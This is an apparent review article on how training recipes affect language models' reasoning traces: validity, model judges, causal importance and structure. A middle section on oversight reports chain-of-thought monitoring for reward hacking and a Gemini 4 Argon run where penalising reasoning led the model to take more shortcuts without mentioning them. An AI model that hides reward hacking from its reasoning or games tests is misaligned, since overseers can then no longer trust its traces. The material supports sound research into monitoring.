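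The swapped traces apparently contributed nothing to the answers. The model with swapped traces reached 82% accuracy, but a model trained to write no trace reached 87.6%. Much of the 82% came from short problems, since nearly half of the problems in that test need four operations or fewer and the swapped model solved almost all of those. At 15 operations it scored 20%, not far above the 15% that a model could get by always answering zero.

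### RLVR on mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used a program to test whether RLVR makes traces more valid. They trained 0.5-billion-parameter models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. Each line of a log gives a cell and those two distances, so a program can check it against the algorithm's rules.

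Further training with GRPO helped the models solve more mazes but did not consistently improve their traces. Models trained on correct traces sometimes became more accurate while their traces became less valid. *Position* (2025) describes the same experiments on models trained with swapped traces. GRPO also made these models more accurate, but the validity of their traces stayed very low.

This is consistent with the argument by Wen and colleagues that rewarding correct answers favours correct reasoning. That argument holds only if correct traces reach the right answer more often than flawed ones. If a model almost never writes a valid trace, GRPO has almost none to reinforce.

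### The reliability of model judges

Most studies use a language model to judge reasoning written in ordinary prose. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Averaged over three prompts, the models' balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so guessing scores 50%.

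The prompt mattered more than the model. A strict prompt that demanded step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because it led models to reject correct proofs. Smaller models more often accepted flawed proofs. Some repeated the flawed argument and approved it, while others filled a gap in the proof without reporting it. Smaller models were also less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row.

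Step checkers can do much worse on harder material. *Hard2Verify* (2025) collected step-by-step human verdicts on frontier models' solutions to recent open-ended problems. A 72-billion-parameter step checker that scored 78.3 at finding errors on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on this set. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a model judge accepted flawed proofs when they presented unfamiliar, incorrect mathematics in a form that looked rigorous.

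An unreliable judge can still be useful for comparing recipes. Suppose a share $e$ of the steps is wrong, and the judge flags a share $s$ of the wrong steps and a share $f$ of the correct ones. The flagged share is then

$$s\,e + f\,(1-e) = f + (s-f)\,e.$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both recipes, the measured gap is the true gap times $(s-f)$, so the judge's errors can shrink a gap but not create one. With $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$, a true rise of 20 points is measured as 12.

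The share of steps a judge flags can't be compared fairly across recipes if the judge's error rates depend on how each recipe makes the model write. Suppose 10% of steps are wrong under both recipes, and the judge flags 80% of those. If differences in style lead it to also flag 20% of correct steps under one recipe and 35% under the other, the total flagged share is 26% for the first and 39.5% for the second, although the reasoning is equally accurate.

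### Local coherence and global validity

Each step of a trace can look fine even when the derivation as a whole is invalid. For example, a solution may correctly check a formula for n = 1, 2 and 3 and then state that it holds for every n, which three cases do not prove.

In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) studied how RLVR affects the local coherence of traces. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K and used GPT-4o to check the traces for false premises, misapplied rules, arithmetic mistakes and missing answer boxes. A trace with none of these errors counted as coherent. They conclude that RLVR improves coherence, most on problems that only the RL model solves, but that coherence does not guarantee a valid solution.

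Their largest result follows from their definitions. On problems that only the RL model solved, about 85% of its traces were coherent, against 0% for the base model. But a trace could count as coherent only if its answer was right, so the base model had to score zero. Problems that both models solved give a fairer comparison, and on these the RL model's traces were also coherent more often, up to 96% of the time.

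Even this comparison depends on a poor judge, GPT-4o, which chose the right label for only 57.8% of the responses that people had labelled. Half of that test set appears to have been error-free, in which case a judge that never found an error would have scored about 50%. GPT-4o scored low partly because it often failed to notice that a response had no answer box. The study is therefore weak evidence that RLVR makes steps more coherent, and it did not measure validity.

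Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used the same model, data and algorithm and got a less favourable result. They checked traces for contradictions, invalid transformations and unsupported jumps, whether or not the answer was right. After training with a reward for the final answer only, accuracy rose from the untrained model's 33.1% to 53.8%, but the share of valid traces fell from 56% to 40%. They scored validity on only 45 questions, so the drop amounts to seven traces and could be chance.

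They also tried rewarding steps that matched the reference solution. This reward alone gave the highest accuracy, 63.7%, but only 22% of the traces were valid, the lowest share of any recipe. The abstract describes these traces as having higher step validity, which the results table contradicts. A mixture of 90% step reward and 10% answer reward raised validity to 60%, with an accuracy of 61.1%.

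Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, made a similar comparison with a better judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro. Its verdicts matched those of human experts well, with an F1 score of 0.90 (F1 accounts for both missed errors and false alarms). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by RL twice, once with a reward that depended only on the final answer and once with a reward from a model that scored the whole trace against a list of requirements for that problem.

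With answer rewards, the model solved 57.9% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, but only 26.7% if the reasoning also had to be sound. With rubric rewards, the figures were 83.9% and 62.6%. Cases of what Mang and colleagues call miracle steps, where a trace jumps to a correct result without deriving it, fell from 175 to 50. Gemini judged the reasoning, but it had also written the rubrics and supplied the scores used to train the reward model, so the rubric-trained model may have learned to satisfy that judge. Mang and colleagues checked by hand and found no bias toward the rubric-trained model's traces.

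This is decent evidence that the reward affects validity. It does not show that answer rewards make traces worse than before training, because the study did not test the untrained model.

### An audit of medical distillation

The most detailed comparison of traces before and after training is in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026). Jiang, Peng and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B on solutions that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written to 10,178 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice test in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They then tested the model on 1,273 other questions.

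To check the reasoning, they took one trace per question and split it into steps. They gave another language model, Kimi-K2.6, the question, the correct answer and a single step, and it labelled the step correct, wrong or uncertain. The error rate excludes uncertain steps.

| | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one response | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 responses | 74.7% | 84.1% |
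| Calibration error (gap between confidence and accuracy) | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Steps flagged as wrong | 30.6% | 50.3% |

Distillation succeeded by every answer-based measure, but it made the student's steps much less reliable, even though only 17.3% of the teacher's own steps were flagged. In one example, the student chose the right option both before and after distillation, but afterward it confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

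The error rates in the table count every step equally, so questions with long traces weigh more. When Jiang and colleagues compared the two models question by question, the error rate rose by an average of 16.1 points, with a 95% interval from 14.5 to 17.7. The distilled model also wrote fewer steps. Its error rate was higher partly because the number of flagged steps per trace rose from 2.4 to 3.2, but more because the number judged correct fell from 5.6 to 3.2.

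Even on the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly in the audited trace, the share of flagged steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, and the average rise per question was 12.1 points. Developers often build training data only from traces with correct answers, but this filter would not have removed the difference.

Two clinicians independently labelled the same 450 steps, 150 each from the base model, the distilled model and the teacher, without knowing which model had written them. With the labels weighted to match the full set of steps, one clinician found errors in 22.8% of the base model's steps and 35.8% of the distilled model's, and the other found them in 23.7% and 36.6%. These rises of about 13 points support Kimi's finding, though their size is uncertain because each model had only 150 steps. The clinicians also found fewer errors than Kimi in both models, so its 50.3% probably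 overestimates the share of wrong steps.

When the teacher kept getting a question wrong, Jiang and colleagues showed it the correct option and asked it to reason towards that. These traces made up 4.3% of the training data and account for part of the effect. Retraining without them reduced the rise in errors on 500 questions from 16.0 to 11.8 points.

The gain in voting accuracy is also narrower than it looks. The average share of correct responses rose only from 71.4% to 76.2%. Distillation corrected the vote on 159 questions, and on 123 of these the correct option had already been the base model's second choice. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a student can learn to pick the right option more often, and to write like an expert, without learning the facts it needs for each claim. Choosing among four options tests few of those facts. This explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge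 they have not identified the cause.

### Whether the judge reacted to style

The base model often wrote numbered outlines and the distilled model wrote smoother prose, so a judge that dislikes confident prose could have produced some of the gap. The main prompt therefore told Kimi to ignore tone, fluency and signs of confidence. Jiang and colleagues also varied the prompt, the style of the text and the judge:

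| Judge and method | Rise in flagged steps, in points |
|---|---|
| Kimi, main prompt | 16.1 |
| Kimi, without seeing the correct answer | 14.2 |
| Kimi, after rewriting each model's steps in the other's style | 18.6 |
| GLM-4-32B, ordinary prompt | 14.3 |
| GLM-4-32B, told to ignore style | 7.7 |
| Hunyuan-A13B, told to ignore style | 7.8 |

The Kimi rows average the rise over questions, while the other rows pool all steps, so small differences between them mean little. Style clearly affected GLM, since telling it to ignore style cut the gap almost in half. For Kimi, the gap remained even after the styles were reversed, although Kimi itself did the rewriting.

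GLM and Hunyuan often disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned its labels at random in the same proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The two clinicians agreed on 81.6% of labels, but chance alone would have produced about 59%, so their kappa was 0.56. For GLM and Hunyuan it was only 0.43. On the steps where those two models agreed, the distilled model's error rate was still 9.8 points higher.

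The support from GLM and Hunyuan is also weak because they abstained on between half and three quarters of the steps. If those steps all count as correct, the gap falls to 1.6 points for GLM and 0.25 for Hunyuan. Kimi abstained on only 4–9% of steps, and its pooled gap stays at about 18 points whether those count as correct or wrong. The case that distillation made the steps worse therefore depends mainly on Kimi and the clinicians.

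One of the more specific findings depended on the judge seeing the correct answer. With the answer visible, Kimi flagged 31.1% of the base model's steps that proposed or compared diagnoses and 61.8% of the distilled model's. With the answer hidden, it flagged 33.2% and 43.3%, and the increase was no longer statistically clear. A judge that can see the correct diagnosis may mark a reasonable alternative as an error.

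### Where distillation did not make traces worse

Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with other students and tests. The accuracies here are for single responses:

| Student | Test | Accuracy | Steps flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | MedQA | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | MedQA | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedQA | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
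| Mistral-7B | MedQA | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | MedMCQA (medical) | 59.6% → 59.4% | 32.2% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K (mathematics) | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | ARC-Challenge (science) | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |

Mistral-7B started with by far the lowest accuracy, and distillation seemed to improve both its answers and its steps. Jiang and colleagues think such a weak student gains basic competence from the teacher's traces, whereas a stronger one mostly learns to imitate expert writing. But Kimi rated 14.9% of the distilled Mistral's steps as uncertain, up from 0.1% before distillation. If all the uncertain steps were wrong, the error rate would be about 57% both before and after distillation, so the improvement in the steps is doubtful.

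The traces hardly changed on ARC-Challenge. The base model already answered most questions correctly, and the explanations are short and closely tied to the answer, which leaves less room for unsupported claims.

GSM8K is harder to classify. Jiang and colleagues treat it as a limit of their result because 8.8% of the teacher's steps were wrong, a higher rate than the base model's, so the student may have copied a less accurate teacher. For someone choosing a recipe, though, the outcome is a milder version of the medical one, with unchanged accuracy and more errors in the steps. The increase ranges from 3.1 to 15.9 points, depending on whether the uncertain steps count as correct or wrong.

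Jiang and colleagues trained each student only once, but step errors on MedQA rose in four separately trained students from two model families, so chance in one training run is unlikely to explain the increase.

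## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A valid trace may play no part in producing the answer. For example, a model may have seen 91 = 7 × 13 often enough in training to answer immediately when asked whether 91 is prime. If its recipe makes it write its reasoning first, it will still try 2, 3, 5 and 7 and report that 7 divides 91. Every line is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the trace. Other answers depend heavily on traces that are too vague to check.

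### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, propose one measure for each problem. For Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), they cut a trace of $T$ tokens after its first $k$ tokens, force the model to answer immediately, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it gave originally. They compare this with $p_T$, the probability after the full trace, and average over all the cuts:

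$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} D_{\text{JS}}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k),\, \text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

Bernoulli($p$) gives probability $p$ to the original answer and $1-p$ to all other answers combined. $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure that researchers also use to compare two models' next-token predictions.

Here are three invented traces of 100 tokens. In each, the answer's probability changes once, and the divergences use natural logarithms.

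| | Probability before the change | Probability after it | Change comes after | Divergence before the change | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 95 tokens | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Trace B | 0.10 | 0.95 | 95 tokens | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Trace C | 0.10 | 0.95 | 10 tokens | 0.43 | 0.04 |

In trace A, the model would almost certainly have given the same answer with no reasoning at all. In trace B, the answer becomes likely only at the end. In trace C, the first ten tokens determine the answer, but the CIR is still low because the other 90 change nothing. A low CIR therefore shows that the answer was stable for most of the trace, which can happen because the model had the answer before it started or because it found it quickly.

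Forcing an early answer also gives the model an unusual input, with reasoning that breaks off mid-sentence followed by a request for the answer. If this format itself lowers the answer's probability, CIR comes out too high, because that drop is unrelated to the missing steps. CIR can also understate dependence, because it tests the effect of removing text but not the effect of making it wrong. For example, the model that recognises 91 might answer "prime" if its trace were edited to say that 7 does not divide 91.

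The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether another reader could get the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues delete the stated answer from the trace, which leaves $t'$, and ask GPT-4o-mini for the answer twice, once with the question $q$ and once without it:

$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(t') = \hat{y}(q, t')\big].$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is GPT-4o-mini's answer, and the score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. A trace that contains only "rotate the matrix, then crop it" will normally score 0, because GPT-4o-mini can't carry out those steps without the matrix, while one that includes the matrix after each operation will normally score 1.

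SR is lenient, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4o-mini can fill in missing steps itself, and a trace that only repeats the question may give it enough information to answer. SR also counts matching answers even if they are wrong. A low score is therefore good evidence that a trace is too vague to check, but a high score is weak evidence that it contains a full derivation.

### RLVR on 40 tasks

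Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded problems that range from geometry to small sudokus. Training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

These counts support the claim that RLVR does not reliably make reasoning more important. They don't show that it usually makes reasoning less important, because CIR would fall on about half the tasks by chance if training had no overall effect on it.

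Tasks with a high CIR before training tended to have a high CIR afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.40), and the correlation was stronger for SR (0.62). Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Where accuracy rose by less, SR fell on 63% of the tasks.

On a geometry task, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations and used them to compute an intersection, and both CIR and SR rose. On a task that requires a series of operations on a matrix, accuracy also improved, but the traces became general plans without the intermediate matrices.

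Yu and colleagues repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer without any reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the final accuracy of the models that reasoned was 5.3 points lower on average than that of the models that didn't. On the other tasks, it was 18 points higher. This comparison is better evidence than CIR alone because it doesn't require interrupting a trace.

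### Two ways to make the reasoning matter

One remedy is a little SFT before RLVR. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had been close to zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out its reasoning as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on these traces without the final answers and then ran RLVR as before. The approximate results at the end of RLVR were:

| Expert traces used in SFT | CIR | SR |
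|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without SFT and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of traces. Reasoning had brought no benefit on tasks like these, compared with models that don't reason, because the model hadn't learned a useful way to reason about them, and RLVR alone did not teach it one. Accuracy would have shown that training without SFT was stuck at 30%, but the low CIR gave a clue about why.

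The other remedy needs no expert traces. Yu and colleagues added the response's SR or CIR, with equal weight, to the reward for a correct answer. To save computation, they measured CIR at every tenth of the trace instead of at every token. Both measures rose, and rewarding one generally improved the other. Final accuracy was about the same as with ordinary RLVR. On tasks that the model could almost never solve, the extra reward didn't reliably improve accuracy, because it contains no information about how to do the task.

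A model can earn a high SR reward by copying the question into its trace. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter version of SR that also deletes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. Similarly, a model could earn a high CIR reward by learning to give poor answers whenever its trace is cut short. SR also improved under the CIR reward, which suggests that the model didn't learn only this. Still, a recipe that trains on CIR or SR needs a different measure to show that its traces have improved.

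### When a model settles on its answer

CIR reduces a whole trace to one number. Other researchers track the answer's probability from step to step to find where it stops changing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, find that a model often switches in a single step from shifting guesses to a stable, confident answer, well before its reasoning ends. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise this point. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

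*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports a similar result from forcing models to answer before they finish reasoning. The answer often stayed the same throughout, and when it changed, it changed only a few times. A large share of the tokens came after the last change.

Those later tokens may still include real checking. When a model correctly checks an answer that is already right, its confidence barely moves, so the checking looks the same as padding. But checking should sometimes catch an error and change the answer. Stopping early lowers accuracy only slightly, which suggests that such corrections are rare once the answer has settled, at least on the questions tested.

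A model can also settle early on a wrong answer and keep it. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined multiple-choice questions that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong. It scored the options before the trace, after each quarter of it and at the end. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option was in first place by the midpoint and stayed there. In the other two thirds, the leading option changed in the second half of the trace, so the later reasoning often affected the answer.

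*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied models that choose whether to call an external tool. In some cases, a probe could predict the choice before the model wrote any reasoning. Changing the model's activations along the probe's direction reversed the choice in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and test. When the choice changed, the trace often contained arguments for the new one. This is direct evidence that a trace can justify a choice that something else caused, although the range is too wide to say how common this is.

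Early settling is far from universal. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), two Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters worked on 200 GSM8K problems. When stopped after the first step, they correctly answered fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved. Accuracy rose gradually as the trace continued. This makes sense for small models doing multi-step arithmetic, where each result depends on the one before. Much of the evidence for early settling comes from multiple-choice questions, where a model can favour an option without working anything out.

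The same paper found a problem with tests that alter a finished trace. Models given a completed trace tended to copy its stated answer without rechecking the steps. Suppose a researcher changes a number in step 2 but leaves "so the answer is 42" at the end. The model repeats 42, and the researcher wrongly concludes that step 2 didn't matter when the model first solved the problem.

Probes have a different weakness. A trace often mentions several candidate answers, and *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows that a probe placed just before one of them may detect that candidate, whether or not it is the final answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the final answer was a stronger signal than the upcoming candidate for Qwen3-8B, and the probe could detect it before the model had written any option. Even so, detecting an answer doesn't show when the model committed to it. *When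 Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) therefore claims only to measure when a model's preference among a fixed set of answers becomes stable, not whether the trace is honest.

### Matched models with and without reasoning training

Most of these studies don't compare training recipes, but in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare three Qwen2.5 models with three models of the same sizes that DeepSeek distilled from R1's traces. At the end of each step, they estimate the probability of the correct answer by applying the model's output layer to its intermediate activations, a technique called the logit lens. They count the model as committed when this probability exceeds 0.3. They then report the share of steps at which the model has either both committed to the answer and stated it in the trace, or done neither.

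For example, if the probability passes 0.3 at step 3 of a ten-step trace and the text states the answer at step 8, the two disagree on steps 3–7 and agreement is 50%. Agreement would also be 50% if the text stated the answer at step 3 and the probability passed 0.3 only at step 8. So a low score alone doesn't show that the model settled on an answer early.

Across nine models and seven tests, average agreement was 61.9%. The matched pairs don't show a consistent effect of training. The last column leaves out MMLU-Pro and recalculates the change from the published scores for the other six:

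| Size | Qwen2.5 | Distilled from R1 | Change, in points | Change without MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 72.4% | 71.9% | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 14B | 50.1% | 55.7% | +5.6 | +5.7 |
| 32B | 66.3% | 55.7% | −10.6 | −1.2 |

The large fall at 32B comes almost entirely from MMLU-Pro, and the scores on that test look suspicious. Four of the nine models scored about 90%, and the other five scored between 13% and 25%. Qwen2.5 scored 90% at 7B, 19% at 14B and 90% at 32B. These differences seem more likely to come from a detail such as how each model writes its answer than from how it reasons.

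Li and colleagues put more weight on a change in the kind of mismatch. They call mismatched steps "confabulated" when the estimated probability hardly changes. At 32B, confabulated steps fell from 57.6% of the recorded mismatches to 37.4% after distillation, while direct contradictions between a confident estimate and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. At 7B, confabulated steps rose slightly, from 53.0% to 57.9%. A monitor built to catch one kind of mismatch might therefore miss many of those in the distilled 32B model.

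The categories overlap, though, and the pairs are imperfectly matched. Li and colleagues compared the distilled models with Qwen's instruction-tuned versions, but DeepSeek started from other Qwen2.5 versions, including a mathematics model at 7B. Some of the differences may therefore come from the instruction tuning rather than the distillation.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the confabulated steps contribute to the answer. Replacing the text of steps classified only as confabulated changed accuracy by 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps reduced accuracy more. This is decent evidence that the answer did not depend on those steps.

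Traces with low agreement can still be useful. Across 35 combinations of model and test, writing a trace tended to raise accuracy most where agreement was lowest (a correlation of −0.42). This correlation depends heavily on ProsQA, a planning test on which traces help a lot but agreement is very low. If a model needs its trace to solve these problems, its answer depends on the trace, whatever the agreement score. Agreement was also almost uncorrelated with a separate measure of how often models settled early. Agreement is better treated as a measure of timing than of causal importance.

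### Traces as evidence for oversight

The reader's purpose determines whether it matters that the answer depends on the trace. Someone checking that 91 is not prime needs only a correct division by 7, even if the model never used that division to reach its answer. For that purpose, checking the steps is enough.

Reading a trace isn't enough to find out why a model acted as it did. Suppose a coding agent rewrites a failing test and its trace describes a reasonable fix. If the trace had no influence on the action, that explanation is poor evidence that the rewrite had an innocent cause. In that case, rewarding or correcting individual steps in the trace may also have little effect on whatever produced the action.

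Traces often contain information that is hard to get elsewhere. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, a language model read the traces of reasoning models such as o3-mini to look for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Reading the traces could work far better than looking only at the models' actions and outputs, and even GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini, was an effective monitor.

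Penalising a model during training for the shortcuts a monitor finds in its traces is risky, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. The monitor makes mistakes, and training rewards any shortcut it misses, so a monitor that works well at the start can later fail to detect shortcuts.

### The Gemini 4 Argon training run

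*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

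Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and was not part of any production model. Terms related to hacking appeared 61% less often in the reasoning. Over the same period, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, so the model seems to have taken more shortcuts while writing about them less.

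A rough calculation shows how misleading the 61% could be. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of responses at the start of the run, and that this number rose by the same 26%. Silent shortcuts would then have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. The count of suspicious words would have fallen by more than half, although openly mentioned shortcuts fell by only about a tenth. A careful reader of the traces would have found almost nine in ten of the shortcuts at the start and nearly two thirds at the end.

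Penalizing traces that mention shortcuts gives a model an incentive to leave them out. Suppose a response earns 1 if it passes the automatic check, whether by solving the task or by a shortcut, and loses 0.5 if its trace mentions a shortcut. A response that passes by a shortcut then earns 0.5 if its trace mentions the shortcut and 1 if it doesn't. Solving the task honestly also earns 1, but if the model rarely does so, training mostly reinforces unmentioned shortcuts.

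In Google's comparison run, the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, and the frequency of hacking-related terms stayed about the same throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, but it comes from one small run, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a large one.

CIR and SR would not necessarily have revealed the problem. A model can work through a shortcut step by step without labeling it as one, and its answer can still depend on the trace, and a reader can still reproduce the answer from it. To detect such omissions, Google had to look for shortcuts in the solutions and compare them with the traces.

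Hu and colleagues propose a way to use a monitor's findings without penalising the model. When the monitor detects a shortcut, their method confines what the model learns from that response to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In their experiments, removing these parameters could also prevent shortcuts that the monitor missed, and the model still learned the intended task. They tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

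## How training changes the structure and habits of traces

Two traces can both be valid and affect the answer, even if one goes straight to a solution and the other tries five approaches and checks each result. To summarise such differences, some researchers turn each trace into a graph or tree whose nodes are steps. Others label behaviours, such as checking, backtracking or admitting uncertainty, and count how often each occurs.

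### Clusters of similar traces

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, compared four public models at each of three sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters): a Qwen2.5 base model, a version trained by RL, one trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and one trained by SFT and then RL. Each model wrote 256 responses to every problem in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

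To count the distinct solutions to a problem, they scored each pair of responses from 0 to 100 by how many short character sequences the two shared. They then merged similar responses into clusters, stopping when the average similarity between clusters fell below 60. They did this separately for correct and incorrect responses. The table gives the average number of clusters per problem for the 1.5-billion-parameter models, with correct clusters first:

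| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.4 / 88.2 | 4.4 / 97.1 | 15.1 / 52.3 |
| RL | 3.3 / 46.1 | 2.3 / 41.1 | 8.0 / 21.0 |
| SFT | 22.2 / 82.2 | 14.4 / 67.2 | 26.4 / 36.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 22.5 / 22.6 | 7.0 / 16.5 | 16.8 / 7.6 |

Matsutani and colleagues conclude that RL removes incorrect paths, while SFT adds correct ones but leaves many incorrect ones. That would explain why developers often do SFT before RL.

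Higher accuracy alone explains part of the pattern, however. A model with ten correct responses can't have more than ten correct clusters, so any recipe that raises accuracy tends to add correct clusters and remove incorrect ones. The fall in correct clusters when RL starts from the base model is more informative, because it happened even though the RL model had more correct responses to cluster. Clustering an equal number of correct responses from each model would be a fairer test.

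The pattern also has exceptions. RL after SFT did not reduce the number of correct clusters on AIME 2024. SFT doesn't always preserve incorrect paths either, since it cut the 7-billion-parameter model's incorrect clusters from 54.4 to 8.4 on HumanEval's programming problems.

Shared character sequences measure wording more than method. Two versions of the same proof can end up in different clusters, so this evidence doesn't establish that SFT teaches new strategies. Matsutani and colleagues also use the loss of correct clusters to explain why base models overtake RL models in pass@k at large $k$. But going from 15 correct clusters to 8 doesn't lower pass@k unless some problems lose all their correct clusters.

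### Graphs of steps

Matsutani and colleagues split the responses into sentences and converted each one with an embedding model, which gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. They grouped the sentences from all four models into 2,000 clusters and treated each cluster as a node. A response is then a path from node to node, and a model's 256 responses to a problem together form one graph.

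They ranked the nodes of each graph by their share of visits. The share $X$ falls roughly exponentially with rank $R$:

$$\log_{10} X(R) = \alpha - \beta R.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.02, the share falls tenfold every 50 ranks. RL made the decay about 2.5 times as steep, and SFT reduced its steepness to about a third, so in this example the share would fall tenfold every 20 ranks after RL and every 150 after SFT. Two other measures changed in the same way: how many other nodes a node connects to, and how often it lies on the shortest route between two others. RL therefore concentrates the traces in fewer kinds of sentence, and SFT spreads them over more. The result held under changes to the number of clusters and the embedding model.

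It is less clear that the training objective causes the difference. Models trained on R1's traces write long responses, which have room for more kinds of sentences. The RL and SFT models also learned from different data, as Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge. They repeated the SFT on another set of reasoning traces and found the same pattern, but that result doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of longer traces.

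Both recipes also increased the proportion of small loops in the graphs, which Matsutani and colleagues link to backtracking and checking. But each graph pools many responses, so detecting backtracking requires following one trace at a time. If one response goes from A to B to C and another goes directly from A to C, the pooled graph contains a loop even though neither response returned to an earlier node.

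### Trees of attempts

*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2025) represents each trace as a tree. Each node is a partial solution, and each edge links a partial solution to the one it builds on. A second layer records the order in which the trace visits the nodes and labels each move as calculation, verification or backtracking.

One of their tasks is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Suppose the numbers are 3, 11, 11 and 12. A model first works out 11 + 11 − 3 + 12 = 31, returns to the start, and then finds (3 − 11 ÷ 11) × 12 = 24. The tree has two branches of three steps each. The trace has a solution count of 2, a success rate of 50% and a jump distance of 6, which is the number of edges between the ends of the two branches. Any further attempt after the correct solution would count as overthinking.

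These measures can reveal differences between models that accuracy doesn't. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini Beta had similar accuracy, but DeepSeek-R1's traces contained more solution attempts and longer jumps, while a larger share of Grok's attempts were correct.

Zeng and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters with the versions DeepSeek distilled from R1. The distilled models tried more solutions and checked more often. Their success rate per attempt was often lower, but their pass@1 on the Game of 24 was still higher. More attempts can make up for a lower success rate. Two independent attempts that each succeed 40% of the time produce at least one right answer 64% of the time, while five at 30% do so 83% of the time. The model must also recognise the right answer, which is easy in this game. On MATH-500, where most problems have only one or two routes to the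 answer, the lower success rate could leave a distilled model less accurate than its base. More exploration is therefore not a general explanation of why distillation raises accuracy.

The students copied the teacher's sequence of actions more closely than its way of dividing up a problem. On MATH-500, the 14-billion-parameter model's similarity to R1 (where 1 is identical) rose from 0.771 to 0.878 for the sequence of actions, but only from 0.715 to 0.728 for the shape of the tree that represents how a problem is divided up.

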